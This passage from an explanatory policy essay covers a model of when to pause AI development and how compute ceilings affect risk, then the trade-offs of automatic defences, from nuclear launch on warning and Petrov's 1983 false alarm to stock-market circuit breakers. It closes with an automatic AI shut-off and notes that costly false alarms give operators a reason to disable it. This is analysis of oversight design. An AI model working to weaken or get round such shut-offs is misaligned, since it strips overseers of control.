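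The AI Futures Project would rather have the extra time late, because more capable AI can help with safety research. Gan tests a version of this in which research becomes three times as productive over the 18 months and half of what people learn at the start no longer applies at the end. The best time to start a 12-month pause then moves to month 9.2, but waiting until then lowers the risk only to 27 per cent, from 30 per cent if the pause starts at once. Pausing too early therefore adds little risk in this case, whereas waiting too long could make things worse.

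Slowing down can also increase the chance of catastrophe if safety research achieves nothing, because dangerous models run for longer before the period ends. In that case, setting minimum shares of computing power for safety and customers raises the chance by 5.4 percentage points, and requiring companies to do AI research with older models raises it by 16.8 points.

All of this depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured. Gan assumes that a month of research at the usual level removes 8.3 per cent of all later danger, but chose that figure to match the AI Futures Project's guess that regulation could cut the risk from 75 to 40 per cent. If half of early safety knowledge stops being useful as AI improves, the plan needs research to be even more productive than Gan assumes. Many experts also put the overall risk much lower than 75 per cent, and surveys of AI researchers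 give medians of 5 to 10 per cent. A lower figure would reduce the hazard and the matching ceiling together, so safety research would have to be just as productive.

The model also assumes that companies obey and that outsiders can measure the hazard, which would be extremely difficult. A monthly ceiling limits total risk less than it seems to, because a company that stayed exactly at the limit for 30 months would create a 77 per cent chance of catastrophe. Gan's model is better evidence about timing than about the size of the risk. If danger rises steeply and safety research takes many months, most of the work must be done before the danger is visible.

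### What fast defences cost

An automatic response saves the time people would spend deciding, but it removes their chance to notice a mistake. The most dangerous example is launch on warning, a policy of firing nuclear missiles when sensors indicate an attack, before any warhead has landed. It is meant to launch the missiles before the enemy can destroy them, but it leaves only minutes to check the sensors.

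On 26 September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, had to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. He reported a false alarm, because he thought an American first strike would involve hundreds of missiles and ground radar had not confirmed the launches. The satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from clouds for rocket flames. Petrov later said he had never been certain. He couldn't have launched anything himself, and his superiors might have had their own doubts. But a system that skipped human judgement would have treated the five missiles as real.

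False alarms are a particular problem for rare threats. Suppose there is a one-in-1,000 chance of a real attack each year, and sensors give a false alarm once every ten years. There would then be 100 false alarms for every real attack, and an automatic system would start a war over each false alarm. Officers who caught 99 of every 100 false alarms would still start one war by mistake for each real attack.

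A country with missile submarines has less need to decide quickly whether to retaliate. An enemy is unlikely to find and destroy every submarine at sea, so the government can wait for proof of an attack and still be able to retaliate.

Stock exchanges use automatic responses more safely, because a mistaken pause in trading does limited damage. After the flash crash of May 2010, American regulators introduced circuit breakers that stopped trading in a share for five minutes if its price moved 10 per cent within five minutes. They later replaced these with limits on how far a price can move, and tightened the rules for the whole market. Since 2013, a 7 per cent fall in the S&P 500 index has stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 20 per cent fall closes the market for the day. The 7 per cent rule stopped trading four times in March 2020, as Covid-19 spread, and each pause gave investors time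 to think before the market reopened.

Even these pauses can cause trouble. On 24 August 2015, nearly 1,300 pauses in individual shares and funds made it harder for traders to work out what some funds were worth. China introduced market-wide circuit breakers in January 2016, with a 15-minute pause after a 5 per cent fall and an early close after 7 per cent. The market closed early on two of the first four trading days, and regulators suspended the rule. The rule may have sped up the fall by making investors rush to sell before a pause stopped them from trading.

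It therefore makes sense to automate responses that people can undo and leave the others to human judgement. People can still decide what to do after a trading pause, whereas a missile launch commits them to a course of action. Disconnecting an AI system from the internet is closer to a trading pause, as long as nobody's life depends on the system.

Suppose there is a 0.1 per cent chance each year that an AI system will cause $1,000 billion of damage, and an automatic shut-off would prevent half of it. The shut-off is worth $500 million a year. If it also stops the system by mistake 20 times a year, at $5 million a time, the false alarms cost $100 million a year and the shut-off is a good investment. Now suppose hospitals and banks come to depend on the system, and each mistaken stop costs $50 million. The false alarms would cost $1 billion a year, and the operator would have a strong reason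 to disable the shut-off even though the threat was just as great. Better monitoring could reduce false alarms. Hospitals and banks could also keep enough trained staff to work without AI for a few hours, so that a mistaken stop would cost less.
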